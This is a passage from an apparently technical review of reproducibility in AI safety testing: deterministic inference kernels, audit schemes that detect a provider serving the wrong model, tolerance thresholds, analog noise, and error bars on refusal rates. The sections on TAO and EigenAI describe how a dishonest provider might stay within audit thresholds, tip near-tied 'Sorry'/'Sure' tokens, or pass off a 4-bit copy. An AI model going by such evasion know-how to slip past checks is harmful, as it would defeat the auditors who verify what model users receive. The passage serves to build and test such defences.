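for all batches $X$ and $X'$, all sizes $n$ and $m$, and all positions $i$ and $j$. In words, the same input gives the same bits in any company. Operations that handle each number separately usually meet this condition already. Thinking Machines had to rewrite the three that add up many numbers: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

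Normalization rescales the vector that represents a token. In the common version, each entry $x_i$ of a vector of length $d$ becomes

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is a learned weight. When the batch is large, each core takes whole vectors and adds up the squares from start to finish. When it is small, there are more cores than vectors, so a fast kernel divides one vector's sum among several cores and the order changes. The simplest remedy is never to divide it. Some cores then sit idle, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

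A matrix multiplication kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each core a tile. A 1,024 by 1,024 output makes 64 tiles of 128 by 128, so 50 of the 114 cores on the H100 that Gond and colleagues used would be idle. A fast kernel avoids this by splitting each dot product across cores and adding the partial results, a method called split-K. It may also switch to another hardware instruction for small batches, and each instruction can add numbers in a different order. A batch-invariant kernel uses one tile size and one instruction throughout.

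This made Thinking Machines' kernels about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on a matrix from Llama 3.1 8B and found a peak speed 63% lower, partly because the kernels did not use newer features of the chip.

Attention is the hardest case because its sums run over the text as well as over each vector. The server caches two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. For each new token, the kernel computes a weighted sum of the values, and the order of that sum can depend on how the server has divided up the text. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and there are 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. It needs five blocks if it handles the cached and new tokens separately (three and two), but only four if it processes all 128 together. Thinking Machines solves this by writing the new keys and values into the cache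 before computing attention, so that the layout is always the same.

A long text also has to be split among cores. The usual kernel chooses the number of pieces to suit the cores available, so it might split 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and two of 500 at another. The batch-invariant version uses a fixed piece size instead. With a size of 256, it always splits those tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

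### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines tested how much ordinary serving varies by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. Each run used greedy decoding and generated 1,000 tokens. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

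Both birthplaces are correct, and the experiment counted different texts from a single prompt without testing whether the differences mattered. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers more evidence on whether they do. A Qwen3 model was given the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K at three levels of server load. Under the standard settings of SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because the changed answers largely cancelled out.

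Someone who only wants the score could therefore ignore the variation. But a safety tester often needs the individual answers too, because one set of working instructions for something dangerous may be the test's most important finding.

### What determinism costs

Thinking Machines timed an 8-billion-parameter model generating 1,000 short completions. This took 26 seconds with vLLM, another open-source serving program. Their first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42.

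Both serving programs soon offered deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's mode is 34% slower on average and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Besides changing the kernels, the developers had to change how the server splits prompts. Suppose the server can process 8,192 prompt tokens in one pass and receives two 6,000-token prompts. Normally it would process all of the first and 2,192 tokens of the second, so where it cut the second prompt would depend on the length of the first. In deterministic mode, it cuts prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

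SGLang's mode also covers sampling at temperatures above zero. A program generates random numbers with a formula that gives the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed, so a tester who records the seed can replay a random draw exactly.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still describes the batch-invariant mode as beta, but the mode now runs on more hardware. An earlier edition of the page required an NVIDIA GPU of the H100 generation or newer. The mode now also runs on the older A100 generation and on some AMD and Intel chips, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page for Huawei's Ascend processors covers two product lines. According to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), the Chinese model developer DeepSeek wrote batch-invariant kernels for its V4 model because identical outputs help with debugging and keep the later stages of training consistent.

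The slowdown has led several groups to look for faster methods. Most ordinary kernels are position-invariant, so moving a request within a batch of the same size does not change its result. If the batch size never changes, batch-invariant kernels are unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues therefore process each prompt alone, then generate tokens in a batch always padded to its maximum size with dummy entries. Qi and colleagues process prompts together but give each one a row of fixed width.

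LLM-42 checks the output after generating it. The server first generates a run of tokens, say 64, with fast ordinary kernels. It then reprocesses them in a single pass of fixed size, which always adds numbers in the same order. If the second pass gives the same tokens, the server releases them. If the two disagree at the 40th token, the server keeps the first 39, takes the 40th from the second pass, and discards the rest. It also replaces the stored keys and values with those from the second pass, so that small differences do not carry over into later tokens. The server uses the second pass's token because every run will give the same one, not because it is more correct.

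The check applies to individual requests, so it barely slows other users' requests. In an example from Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 maintained 911.

Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the serving program picks a different kernel, or different settings for it, as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few values through which the batch affects that choice (three for attention in Llama 3.1 70B) and fixes them before the service starts.

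| Method | What stays the same | Measured cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Order of addition in every kernel | 24–46% more time with its two faster attention kernels (LMSYS) |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Order of addition in every kernel | 118–150% more time (Qi and colleagues) |
| CoRun | Size of the padded batch | 68% more time for one example step (Zhao and colleagues) |
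| BlockLock, in vLLM | Shape of the batch | 5–7% more time (Qi and colleagues) |
| LLM-42 | Size of the checking pass | 3% more median delay when 2% of requests use it (Gond and colleagues) |
| Detent | Choice of kernel | 4–17% more delay per token (Xin and colleagues) |

These figures come from different models, chips and loads, and most of the groups were measuring their own systems. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the existing modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as ordinary serving, with the largest slowdowns on servers whose queues kept growing. Even so, the newer methods make it hard to argue that exact reproduction on a digital machine is too slow.

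A deterministic mode can also give varying results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two configurations each of the vLLM and SGLang modes, comparing logits bit for bit while varying the batch, how the prompt was divided and the use of cached text. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test on Gemma 3 4B. Llama 3.1 is on vLLM's list of validated models and Gemma 3 is not, so a tester should check the particular model before relying on the setting.

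Qin and colleagues built their own engine and used software to prove that it always gives the same output for the same input, assuming, among other things, that its kernel compiler works correctly. They note that their definition of determinism requires the logits to be the same each time but not to be correct.

### Rerunning an answer to catch a cheat

If honest reruns always match, an auditor can detect a substituted model by comparing outputs byte by byte. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service built on this idea. Each request specifies the software package, GPU type, driver, decoding rule and seed. The operator runs the request, then publishes an encrypted record and a signed receipt containing a hash of the output, a short code that changes if the output does. For a limited time afterwards, anyone can challenge the result. A committee then reruns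 the request inside secure hardware, and the operator loses a deposit if the outputs don't match. Alves and colleagues argue that if honest runs differed by even one bit, no one could tell an innocent difference from a dishonest one.

In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, every hash matched. Making the computation deterministic added about 1.8% to the running time with batches of eight requests, though this figure may not hold for a large public service. Testing also revealed nondeterminism from faulty memory, which turning on the hardware's error correction resolved. This supports the debugging argument, since a checker that tolerated small differences could have missed the fault.

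In the experiment, no output hashes matched between an A100 and an H100. The hashes covered the logits as well as the text, and the logits differed by only about one part in ten million, so the text may often have been the same. All these runs still fail the exact standard, so EigenAI requires the operator and the committee to use the same type of GPU.

### Where exact reproduction stops

The other deterministic systems have the same restriction. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude different hardware, kernel versions, number formats and numbers of GPUs per model from their guarantee. Qi and colleagues and Xin and colleagues also promise identical results only within one deployment. Some kernels give the same bits whether a model runs on one GPU or several, but they do not guarantee the same bits on different chips. Computing in FP32, as Yuan and colleagues recommend, makes disagreements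 rarer but does not rule them out.

This matters more because the provider usually chooses the stack, and an outsider with access only to the public service cannot turn on a deterministic mode. LLM-42 lets a user request determinism for a single prompt, but a dishonest provider could use that flag to decide which requests to answer with the real model. EigenAI avoids this by issuing a receipt for every request. Checking a receipt still requires rerunning the model with its weights, so companies that keep their weights secret would have to trust the auditor or the secure hardware with them.

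Read noise on an analog chip is physical, so no kernel or driver setting can turn it off. Fixing the seed does not help either, because the noise comes from the devices, not a formula. Averaging 100 readings would cut the noise to a tenth but take a hundred times the work, and two such averages would still differ in their last bits. Under the exact standard, no safety result from such a chip could count as reproduced unless the noise happened to leave every token unchanged. Anyone who accepts results from analog hardware therefore needs another standard, at least for that hardware.

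### Keeping a reference stack for audits

A defender of exact reproduction can reply that the developer could run every official safety test on one reference stack, with a fixed GPU type, driver and set of kernels, instead of on the public service. Any auditor with the same equipment and weights could then replay a disputed refusal exactly, even if the public service used a mixture of chips.

But the reference stack then differs from the deployed system. If the deployed model is a 4-bit copy, a 16-bit reference run tests different weights. If it runs on an analog chip, a digital reference run leaves out that chip's programming noise.

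Even when the weights are the same, an exact replay can hide how fragile a result is. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are nearly tied at the start of an answer, the reference stack will produce the same one every time. The tester may record a stable refusal while some users of the ordinary service get the instructions they asked for. To discover this, the tester has to vary the stack or check how close the top two tokens were.

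The developer could close much of this gap by also using the deterministic stack to serve the public, which is realistic given the overhead that Xin and colleagues measured for Detent. But each safety result would still apply only to a narrow set of conditions. Xin and colleagues tuned Detent once for eight simultaneous requests and again for 64, and the two settings compute the attention sums in different orders. On GSM8K, the Qwen3 model got 1,233 problems right with the first setting and 1,242 with the second, on the same chips with the same weights. A developer who retuned the service for heavier traffic would have to run the safety tests again.

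## The case for agreement within an error bound

An auditor who reruns a disputed answer on a different type of GPU will usually get slightly different logits, even if the provider was honest. Supporters of tolerance reproduction conclude that a check should accept any result that legitimate arithmetic could have produced and reject the rest. Yao and colleagues built TAO on this principle. They argue that the last few bits rarely affect what users see, and that forcing every machine to add in the same order means giving up the chip makers' fast, mature libraries.

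It is hard to decide how much difference is legitimate. Engineers who test GPU kernels usually choose a tolerance by hand, and *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) found that they often choose badly. One test of a BF16 kernel allowed an absolute error of 10,000. The default tolerances in PyTorch, a popular neural network framework, rejected 24% of correct runs in one kernel library. In 11 open-source libraries, developers loosened their tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them, which supports Thinking Machines' worry about loosened tests.

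No single tolerance would work for every computation and input. For one normalization kernel, the smallest tolerance that passed every correct run was up to 20 times larger for some kinds of input than for others. A defensible tolerance therefore has to be derived from the computation and its inputs.

### Two limits for every operator

TAO sets a theoretical limit and an empirical limit for each operator, an individual step in a model's software such as a matrix multiplication. The models that Yao and colleagues tested each have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators.

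The theoretical limit comes from the rounding bounds for sums, extended to other kinds of calculation. Softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, is a good example. The software subtracts the largest logit from all of them, takes exponentials, adds these up and divides each one by the total. Each step inherits the errors of the previous steps and adds some rounding of its own. For a step $f$ whose inputs $x_i$ already have errors of up to $\varepsilon_{x_i}$, TAO uses

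$$\varepsilon_f \le \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|\varepsilon_{x_i} + u\,|\hat f|$$

where $\hat f$ is the computed result and $u$ the unit roundoff. The first term is the inherited error and the second is the new rounding. At the end of the operator, each number in the output has its own limit. TAO can calculate this limit with either the strict worst-case bound for sums or the smaller probabilistic one.

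Yao and colleagues set the empirical limit by running 50 sample inputs through each model on four types of GPU and comparing every operator's output between every pair of GPUs. The size of an output can change with the length of the input, so they recorded percentiles of the differences instead of a limit for each number. They took the largest value of each percentile over all inputs and pairs, then tripled it for safety. If the largest 95th percentile for some operator was one millionth, TAO allows three millionths, so at most 5% of the numbers in an honest output should differ by more than that. A result must stay within the limit at every percentile, so it can fail because too many numbers are slightly off, even if none is far off.

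### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Before the service starts, the model's owner publishes hashes of the weights, the list of operators and the empirical thresholds. Nobody can then change a weight or loosen a threshold without changing a hash. The hashes form a Merkle tree, which has a single hash at the top and lets someone prove that one weight matrix belongs to the published model without sending the rest.

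A provider runs each request on its own hardware. It posts a hash of the input and output, along with a description of the hardware and number format, and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a fixed period, the result stands. The prototype keeps these records on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, but a trusted central service could keep them instead.

Anyone with the weights and similar computing power can rerun the request and start a dispute if the outputs differ by more than the thresholds allow. Suppose the model has 4,096 operators and the provider tampered with operator 3,000. The provider splits the sequence into two halves and commits to the values that enter and leave each half. The challenger recomputes both and finds that the first half agrees within the thresholds but the second does not. The two parties accept the values entering the second half and split it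 again. After 12 rounds, only operator 3,000 is left. Splitting into eight pieces per round instead of two takes four rounds.

At that point both sides agree on the operator and its inputs, so they only have to settle whether the output is acceptable. If any number in the output is outside the theoretical limit, a calculation is enough to show that the provider was wrong, and the provider loses its deposit. Otherwise, the challenger can ask a committee to rerun the operator and vote on whether the output meets the empirical thresholds. The vote works only if most of the committee is honest.

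TAO searches for the faulty operator because a worst-case limit for the whole network would be useless. Such a limit has to allow for every operator making its largest possible error and later operators magnifying it. If each of 1,000 operators could magnify an incoming error by 2%, the limit would grow by a factor of about 400 million, and the check would accept almost anything. Checking an operator on agreed inputs excludes errors from earlier operators. The actual differences between GPUs stayed, on average, between about one millionth and one hundred-thousandth throughout the network, apart from a few spikes, so they didn't build up as the worst case allows.

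The search also takes little compute. It took 11 to 13 rounds with two pieces per round, and the challenger's total work was between 0.39 and 1.24 times one run of the model. Most results would never be challenged, so the provider's penalty has to make up for the low chance of being caught. If cheating saves a dollar per request and someone checks 5% of requests, the penalty must be more than about 20 dollars.

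TAO fixes its thresholds in advance, so every dispute has a definite outcome. This partly answers Alves and colleagues, who expect disputes to be ambiguous without bit-level reproducibility. Calculation alone can settle disputes over large deviations, but the outcome for small ones depends on a vote and on how well the thresholds were calibrated.

The procedure also requires access that most outsiders do not have. A challenger needs the weights and the values passed between operators, so Yao and colleagues intend TAO for open models, or for regulated settings where authorized verifiers can rerun a private model. An auditor who can see only a chatbot's output text needs other methods.

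### Honest runs and deliberate deviations

The tests ran an image classifier (ResNet-152), two language models (BERT-large and Qwen3-8B) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion v1-5) on four NVIDIA GPUs (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For the language models, the measured differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. For ResNet-152, the differences were about as large as the limits. TAO uses the chip maker's ordinary kernels with PyTorch's deterministic settings turned on, which added 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B.

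Yao and colleagues also simulated an attack by a dishonest provider. For every model except Stable Diffusion, they looked for small changes to intermediate values that would switch the model's answer to a chosen alternative while staying within the limits. They sorted the alternatives into five groups by how far each was behind the original answer. The table gives the highest success rate in any group.

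| Limit | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical limit, probabilistic form | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Theoretical limit, strict worst case | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

The empirical thresholds stopped every attempt, even when Yao and colleagues tripled their width. The strict worst-case limit, the only one that holds without assumptions about how rounding errors behave, gave the language models much weaker protection.

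TAO raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, which is encouraging but compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. The test also ran on the same types of GPU used to set the thresholds. Yao and colleagues expect that new chips or kernels could trigger disputes between honest parties until someone recalibrates the thresholds.

The 0% success rate should be read with similar caution. Most of the chosen alternatives were far behind the leading token. For Qwen3-8B, even the closest group was about 18 logits behind on average, while the margin between "know" and "have" in the example from Yuan and colleagues was only 0.12. Failed attempts in that closest group still narrowed the gap by an average of 0.77 logits under the tightest thresholds, and by 2.05 under thresholds three times as wide. These figures suggest that a dishonest provider could tip a near tie, and the experiment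 doesn't rule it out.

### Two faithful runs, two verdicts

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares two authors with TAO, uses the term "computational integrity" for assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. TAO provides this assurance. A safety tester also wants to know whether a second run would reach the same verdict, which is a separate question.

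In the wifi example, the provider's run could begin with "Sorry" and the auditor's with "Sure" even though every operator in both runs is well within its thresholds. Both computations would be faithful, but the judge would label one answer a refusal and the other unsafe. Conversely, a provider that secretly serves a 4-bit copy of the model should fail TAO's check, even if the copy refuses the request in the same words as the original.

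Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, shows that faithful runs can diverge. The experiments used 8-bit versions of three Qwen3 models and two standard kernels for matrix multiplication. Each kernel repeated its own results exactly, and both had passed checks that allowed a difference of one BF16 step. With greedy decoding, the two kernels still produced different text for all eight prompts at every model size.

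A tighter tolerance would not have helped, because one step is the smallest difference between two different BF16 numbers. Chen also planted five kinds of rounding fault in a kernel's final stage, and four escaped every check because they never changed an output by more than one step. More generally, Shi notes that a check that accepts every legal output must also accept a faulty kernel whenever that kernel's output is legal.

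Chen advises anyone who needs identical results to remove the differences in rounding that made a tolerance necessary. An 8-bit model multiplies its integer results by scale factors, and the two kernels rounded differently when doing this. Multiplying by a power of two normally causes no rounding, so Chen rebuilt the models using only powers of two as scale factors. The two kernels then gave identical text for all eight prompts at all three model sizes. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by between -0.28% and +0.48%. However, this method returns to exact reproduction instead of relying on an error bound, and it requires slightly different weights.

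Yao and colleagues recognize that tolerated differences can change which token has the highest logit, and they suggest agreeing on a tie-break rule in advance. For example, if the top two logits are within 0.1 of each other, the software could choose the token that comes first in the vocabulary. Two runs that put "Sorry" and "Sure" in opposite orders by a margin of 0.02 would then agree. But suppose "Sorry" comes first in the vocabulary and "Sure" leads by 0.099 in one run and 0.101 in the other. The first run now chooses "Sorry" and the second "Sure", although both would have chosen "Sure" without the rule. The rule moves the point at which two runs can disagree from a gap of zero to a gap of 0.1, and there is little reason to expect fewer gaps close to 0.1 than close to zero.

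A wide margin between the top two logits gives a firmer guarantee. If no logit differs by more than $\varepsilon$ between two honest runs, and this margin exceeds $2\varepsilon$ at every step of one run, greedy decoding must produce the same text in both. Proving a value for $\varepsilon$ would require propagating an error bound through the whole network, which TAO avoids. Calibration could provide an estimate instead, and a tester could then report which refusals had a wide enough margin to stay the same on a different machine.

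### Hardware that does not follow the standard

All of TAO's results are for FP32, and Yao and colleagues also turned off TF32, a faster mode that keeps only 11 significant bits of each input. Providers usually run language models in BF16 or smaller formats on tensor cores, the parts of a GPU built for matrix multiplication. TAO's theoretical limits assume that the hardware follows IEEE 754, the standard that specifies how each floating-point operation rounds. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) reports that tensor cores don't follow it. An A100, for instance, adds eight FP16 products and the running total in one operation. It shifts the smaller numbers to line up with the largest, which can discard their lowest bits. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) reports that the equivalent circuits in recent AMD chips also depart from the standard, and that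 their behaviour varies even between chips from one vendor.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four products: 65,504, 0.001, -65,504 and 0.001. Their exact sum is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 GPU returns 0.0020, and its L40S returns 0. The usual worst-case bound for FP32 sums would accept both answers, because it allows an error of about 0.03 here, which is about 15 times the exact sum.

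In other cases the hardware's error can exceed the limit. In a stress test, Shi added one large product to many tiny ones on an A100, and the GPU dropped the tiny ones. The error was up to 1.97 times what Shi's method allowed at the time. Dropping bits also pushes sums toward zero, so the errors no longer average out as the probabilistic bound assumes. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found a related problem in software that proves limits on a network's output. Even if a limit is correct for the exact output, the deployed network's floating-point output can violate it, and they say every leading verifier they know of has this weakness.

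Shi first measures how each type of GPU behaves, then uses those measurements to calculate a separate limit for every output of a kernel. This method raised no false alarms in 33,960 correct runs on each of two GPUs. It caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83. The tests included BF16 and FP16, so operator-level tolerance can work in the formats that providers use. But Shi tested 13 operators separately, and nobody has yet shown that a TAO-style dispute over a whole BF16 language model would work as well.

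Badash and colleagues would rather avoid tolerances, arguing that accepting differences as "small enough" gives no formal guarantee against a provider who exploits them. Their system reproduces a tensor core's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, and it matched every bit in tests on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. With it, an auditor could check a matrix multiplication exactly without owning the same GPU. The auditor would still need to know the order in which the kernel combined its partial sums, which can depend on the batch.

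### Tolerances for analog noise

TAO's theoretical limit has no equivalent for analog hardware, because no standard specifies how far a stored conductance may be from its target. Aktukmak and Roberts (2026), in *Closed-Form Optimal Weight Splitting for Matrix–Vector Multiply on Noisy In-Memory Accelerators*, describe an analog array's error budget as "stochastic". Their noise figure, about 2% of the signal in a simulated array, combines programming errors, voltage sag, converter rounding and the distribution of the numbers in the calculation. They conclude that it must be calibrated for each device and workload.

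Empirical thresholds are harder to set for analog chips than for GPUs. One H100 can stand in for the others because they are all built to do the same arithmetic, but analog chips of the same design differ from one another. Suppose testers compare four chips with a digital reference and record the largest error for each operator. A fifth chip from the same production line has a one in five chance of exceeding that maximum on any given operator, and a model has thousands of operators. A safety factor could cover the excess but would make the check looser, and the calibration would eventually go out of date as the chips drift.

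The thresholds would also have to be very wide. In the earlier example based on measurements of a PCM chip, the error was about 12% of a typical output. Aktukmak and Roberts's formula gives about the same error for rounding every weight to a signed 4-bit number on an exact machine. A threshold wide enough to pass an honest provider using the analog chip would therefore also pass a digital provider that secretly served the 4-bit copy, at least if the auditor judged only by the size of the error. The published hash of the weights wouldn't help, because it identifies the file the provider should have used but can't show whether the provider used it.

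An analog chip can also detect its own faults by storing an extra column of weights that makes all the outputs add up to zero. If there are $n$ columns in total and ordinary noise can move each output by up to $\delta$, the sum can be off by as much as $n\delta$ even without a fault, so the check has to allow that much. Noise can also cancel up to $n\delta$ of the change that a fault in one column makes to the sum, so the check is certain to detect only faults larger than $2n\delta$. With 128 columns and noise of up to 2% of a typical output, a fault would have to be more than five times the size of a typical output for detection to be certain.

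Adding check columns can lower the detection threshold, and Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved how far in many cases in *Tight Lower Bounds on The Single-Error Detection Threshold for Analog Error-Correcting Codes*. One of those cases is eight check columns out of 128, where the best possible threshold is $32\delta$, or 64% of a typical output. A check like this could catch a broken column, but the error from a 4-bit copy would be far too small to trigger it. To detect a change that small, an auditor would have to look for a pattern across many outputs, because each one could pass on its own.

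## The case for statistical reproduction

Most people who use a language model get sampled answers, so two users who ask the same question can get different replies even if the hardware's arithmetic is perfect. Supporters of statistical reproduction therefore treat the refusal rate, not the transcript, as the result of a safety test. A second laboratory reproduces the result if its estimate of that rate is compatible with the first. Rounding, batching and analog read noise only add scatter to the estimate.

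In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, a guide for researchers who use these models to produce data, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) conclude that outputs are "draws from a distribution" and not fixed measurements. They add that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a company's proprietary interface, so an outside tester may have no stricter standard than statistical reproduction.

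### The margin of error on a refusal rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible prompts. If a model refuses a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent prompts, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 500 prompts and a 95% refusal rate, the standard error is about 1 percentage point (0.97). The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 93.1% to 96.9%. If a second laboratory draws its own 500 prompts from the same population, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The results are therefore compatible if they are within about 2.7 points of each other.

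Two results can be statistically compatible even when the model has changed. If its rate fell from 95% to 93%, it would fail 40% more often, but two laboratories with 500 prompts each would detect the change only about a quarter of the time. To detect it four times out of five, each would need about 2,200 prompts. A laboratory could therefore "reproduce" almost any result by running a small enough test. To show that two rates agree, it has to state the largest difference it would accept, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

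The formula also fails near 100%, where safety results often are. One failure in 500 gives a refusal rate of 99.8% and an interval that extends to 100.2%. With no failures, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the test proved the model perfectly safe.

When a test produces no failures, the tester can still calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate $q$. The chance of passing all of 1,000 independent trials is $(1-q)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.3%. This is the 95% upper limit, so a model that passed every trial could still fail about 3,000 times in a million similar requests.

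If the tester asked 100 prompts ten times each, the 1,000 answers may be worth little more than 100 independent trials, and the limit could be as high as 3%. The limit also applies only to the kind of request tested and the machine that answered it.

### Which repeats help

Miller splits the variance of a measured rate into two parts. One comes from the choice of prompts, because the model refuses some more readily than others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise. The other, which Wang calls prediction noise, comes from the model answering the same prompt differently each time. With $K$ answers to each of $n$ prompts, the variance is

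$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}{K}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the probability that the model refuses prompt $i$. Collecting more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term.

If a model refuses every prompt with probability 0.95, all the variance in its measured refusal rate is prediction noise, and taking ten answers instead of one to each of 500 prompts cuts the standard error from 0.97 percentage points to 0.31. If a second model always refuses 95% of the prompts and never refuses the other 5%, its refusal rate is the same, but repeats add no information and the standard error stays at 0.97 points. A tester who treated the second model's 5,000 answers as independent would wrongly report 0.31.

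Related prompts, such as twenty rewordings of one request, cause the same problem. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes this correction.

Hardware and judges add further variance. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, explains generalizability theory, which deals with several sources at once. The analyst first estimates how much each source contributes, then projects the error for a planned number of prompts, models and runs. A simplified version for a safety test would be

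$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{nK} + \frac{\sigma_H^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{J}$$

for $M$ machines and $J$ judges. The first two terms are data noise and prediction noise. The other two are the variance of the whole rate between machines and between judges. The formula leaves out interactions, such as a judge who is strict only about certain topics.

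Hardware contributes to more than one term:

| Source of variation | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Another set of 500 is harder to refuse | More prompts |
| Sampling | The draw lands on "Sure" instead of "Sorry" | More answers per prompt, or more prompts |
| Hardware errors that change between runs | Batch size, analog read noise | More answers under varied conditions, or more prompts |
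| Hardware errors fixed for one machine | Choice of kernels, analog programming noise | More machines |
| A judge's inconsistency | Two labels for the same text | Repeated labels, or more prompts |
| A judge's general strictness | Partial answers always count as refusals | More judges |

A machine's fixed errors may turn some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals, and these changes partly cancel over many prompts. Any net shift in the refusal rate appears in every run on that machine, so only testing on other machines, or other analog chips, can reveal it.

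Suppose prompts and sampling together give a standard error of 0.97 points, with a little over half of that variance coming from the prompts. Suppose also that scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points across machines and about 2 across judges. With one machine and one judge, the total standard error is 2.3 points. Collecting ten times as many answers to the same prompts reduces it only to 2.2. Having three more judges label the original answers reduces it to 1.5, without running the tested model again.

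In practice, the judge is often the largest source of variance. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimated these components for a chat benchmark and for simulated therapy sessions, both scored for quality by judge models. On the chat benchmark, individual scores varied most between prompts, but differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in the final average, because averaging over prompts doesn't remove them. Larsen's two judges differed by nearly 4 points on the same model's refusals, while the standard error for 876 prompts was about 1.3 points.

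Running the same judge again would not reveal such a shift. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle images, rescored identical answers three times and found very little variation. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that changing a judge's temperature moved its score by at most 0.6 points, while changing the format of its instructions moved it by more than 5 points in one pairing of judge and model. The effect of format varied across pairings, so a tester cannot correct for it by a fixed amount.

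*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in deployment, to find the largest source of measurement error before running the full test. For a safety evaluation, the pilot would include at least a few different serving stacks.

A second laboratory can make a much more precise comparison by using the same prompts as the first. Suppose that, out of 500 prompts, 12 get a refusal only from the first laboratory and 8 only from the second. The refusal rates differ by 0.8 points, and the standard error of this difference is 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 if the laboratories had used different prompts. Wang reports a larger improvement on a programming test with 164 problems. Two models had to differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant, but pairing the results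 and averaging repeated answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

Agreement on one set of prompts is weak evidence about other prompts. Wang points out that the spread between repeated runs, which some evaluators report as the only uncertainty, does not include data noise. That spread is the right measure if only those particular prompts matter, as with a fixed list of requests that a developer has promised to block.

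### Background temperature

Testers can also measure how much a service varies when there should be no sampling at all. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express this variation as a temperature. If a service set to temperature zero varies as much as a perfectly stable system would at temperature 0.05, its equivalent temperature is 0.05. Background temperature is the average over the conditions in which the service runs:

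$$T_{\text{bg}} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[T_n(I)\right]$$

Here $I$ stands for the hardware, kernels, number format, batch and load, and $T_n(I)$ is the equivalent temperature under those conditions. No perfectly stable system exists, so Messina and Scotta use a small open model in a controlled setup as the reference. Their first estimate, for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, had four steps:

1. They sent the service 200 questions, 100 times each, at temperature zero, and limited every answer to 32 tokens.
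2. For each question, they calculated the share of answers that matched the most common one exactly. A share of 1 means that all 100 were identical.
3. They put the same questions to the reference model 32 times each at a range of temperatures from 0 to 1, and calculated the same shares.
4. They chose the temperature at which the reference model's 200 shares were distributed most like the service's. Their measure of mismatch was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

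They then repeated the comparison with a second reference model and averaged the two estimates. They tested three other services with a shorter set of 30 questions.

| Service at temperature zero | Estimate with SmolLM3-3B | Estimate with Llama-3.2-3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| grok-3-mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
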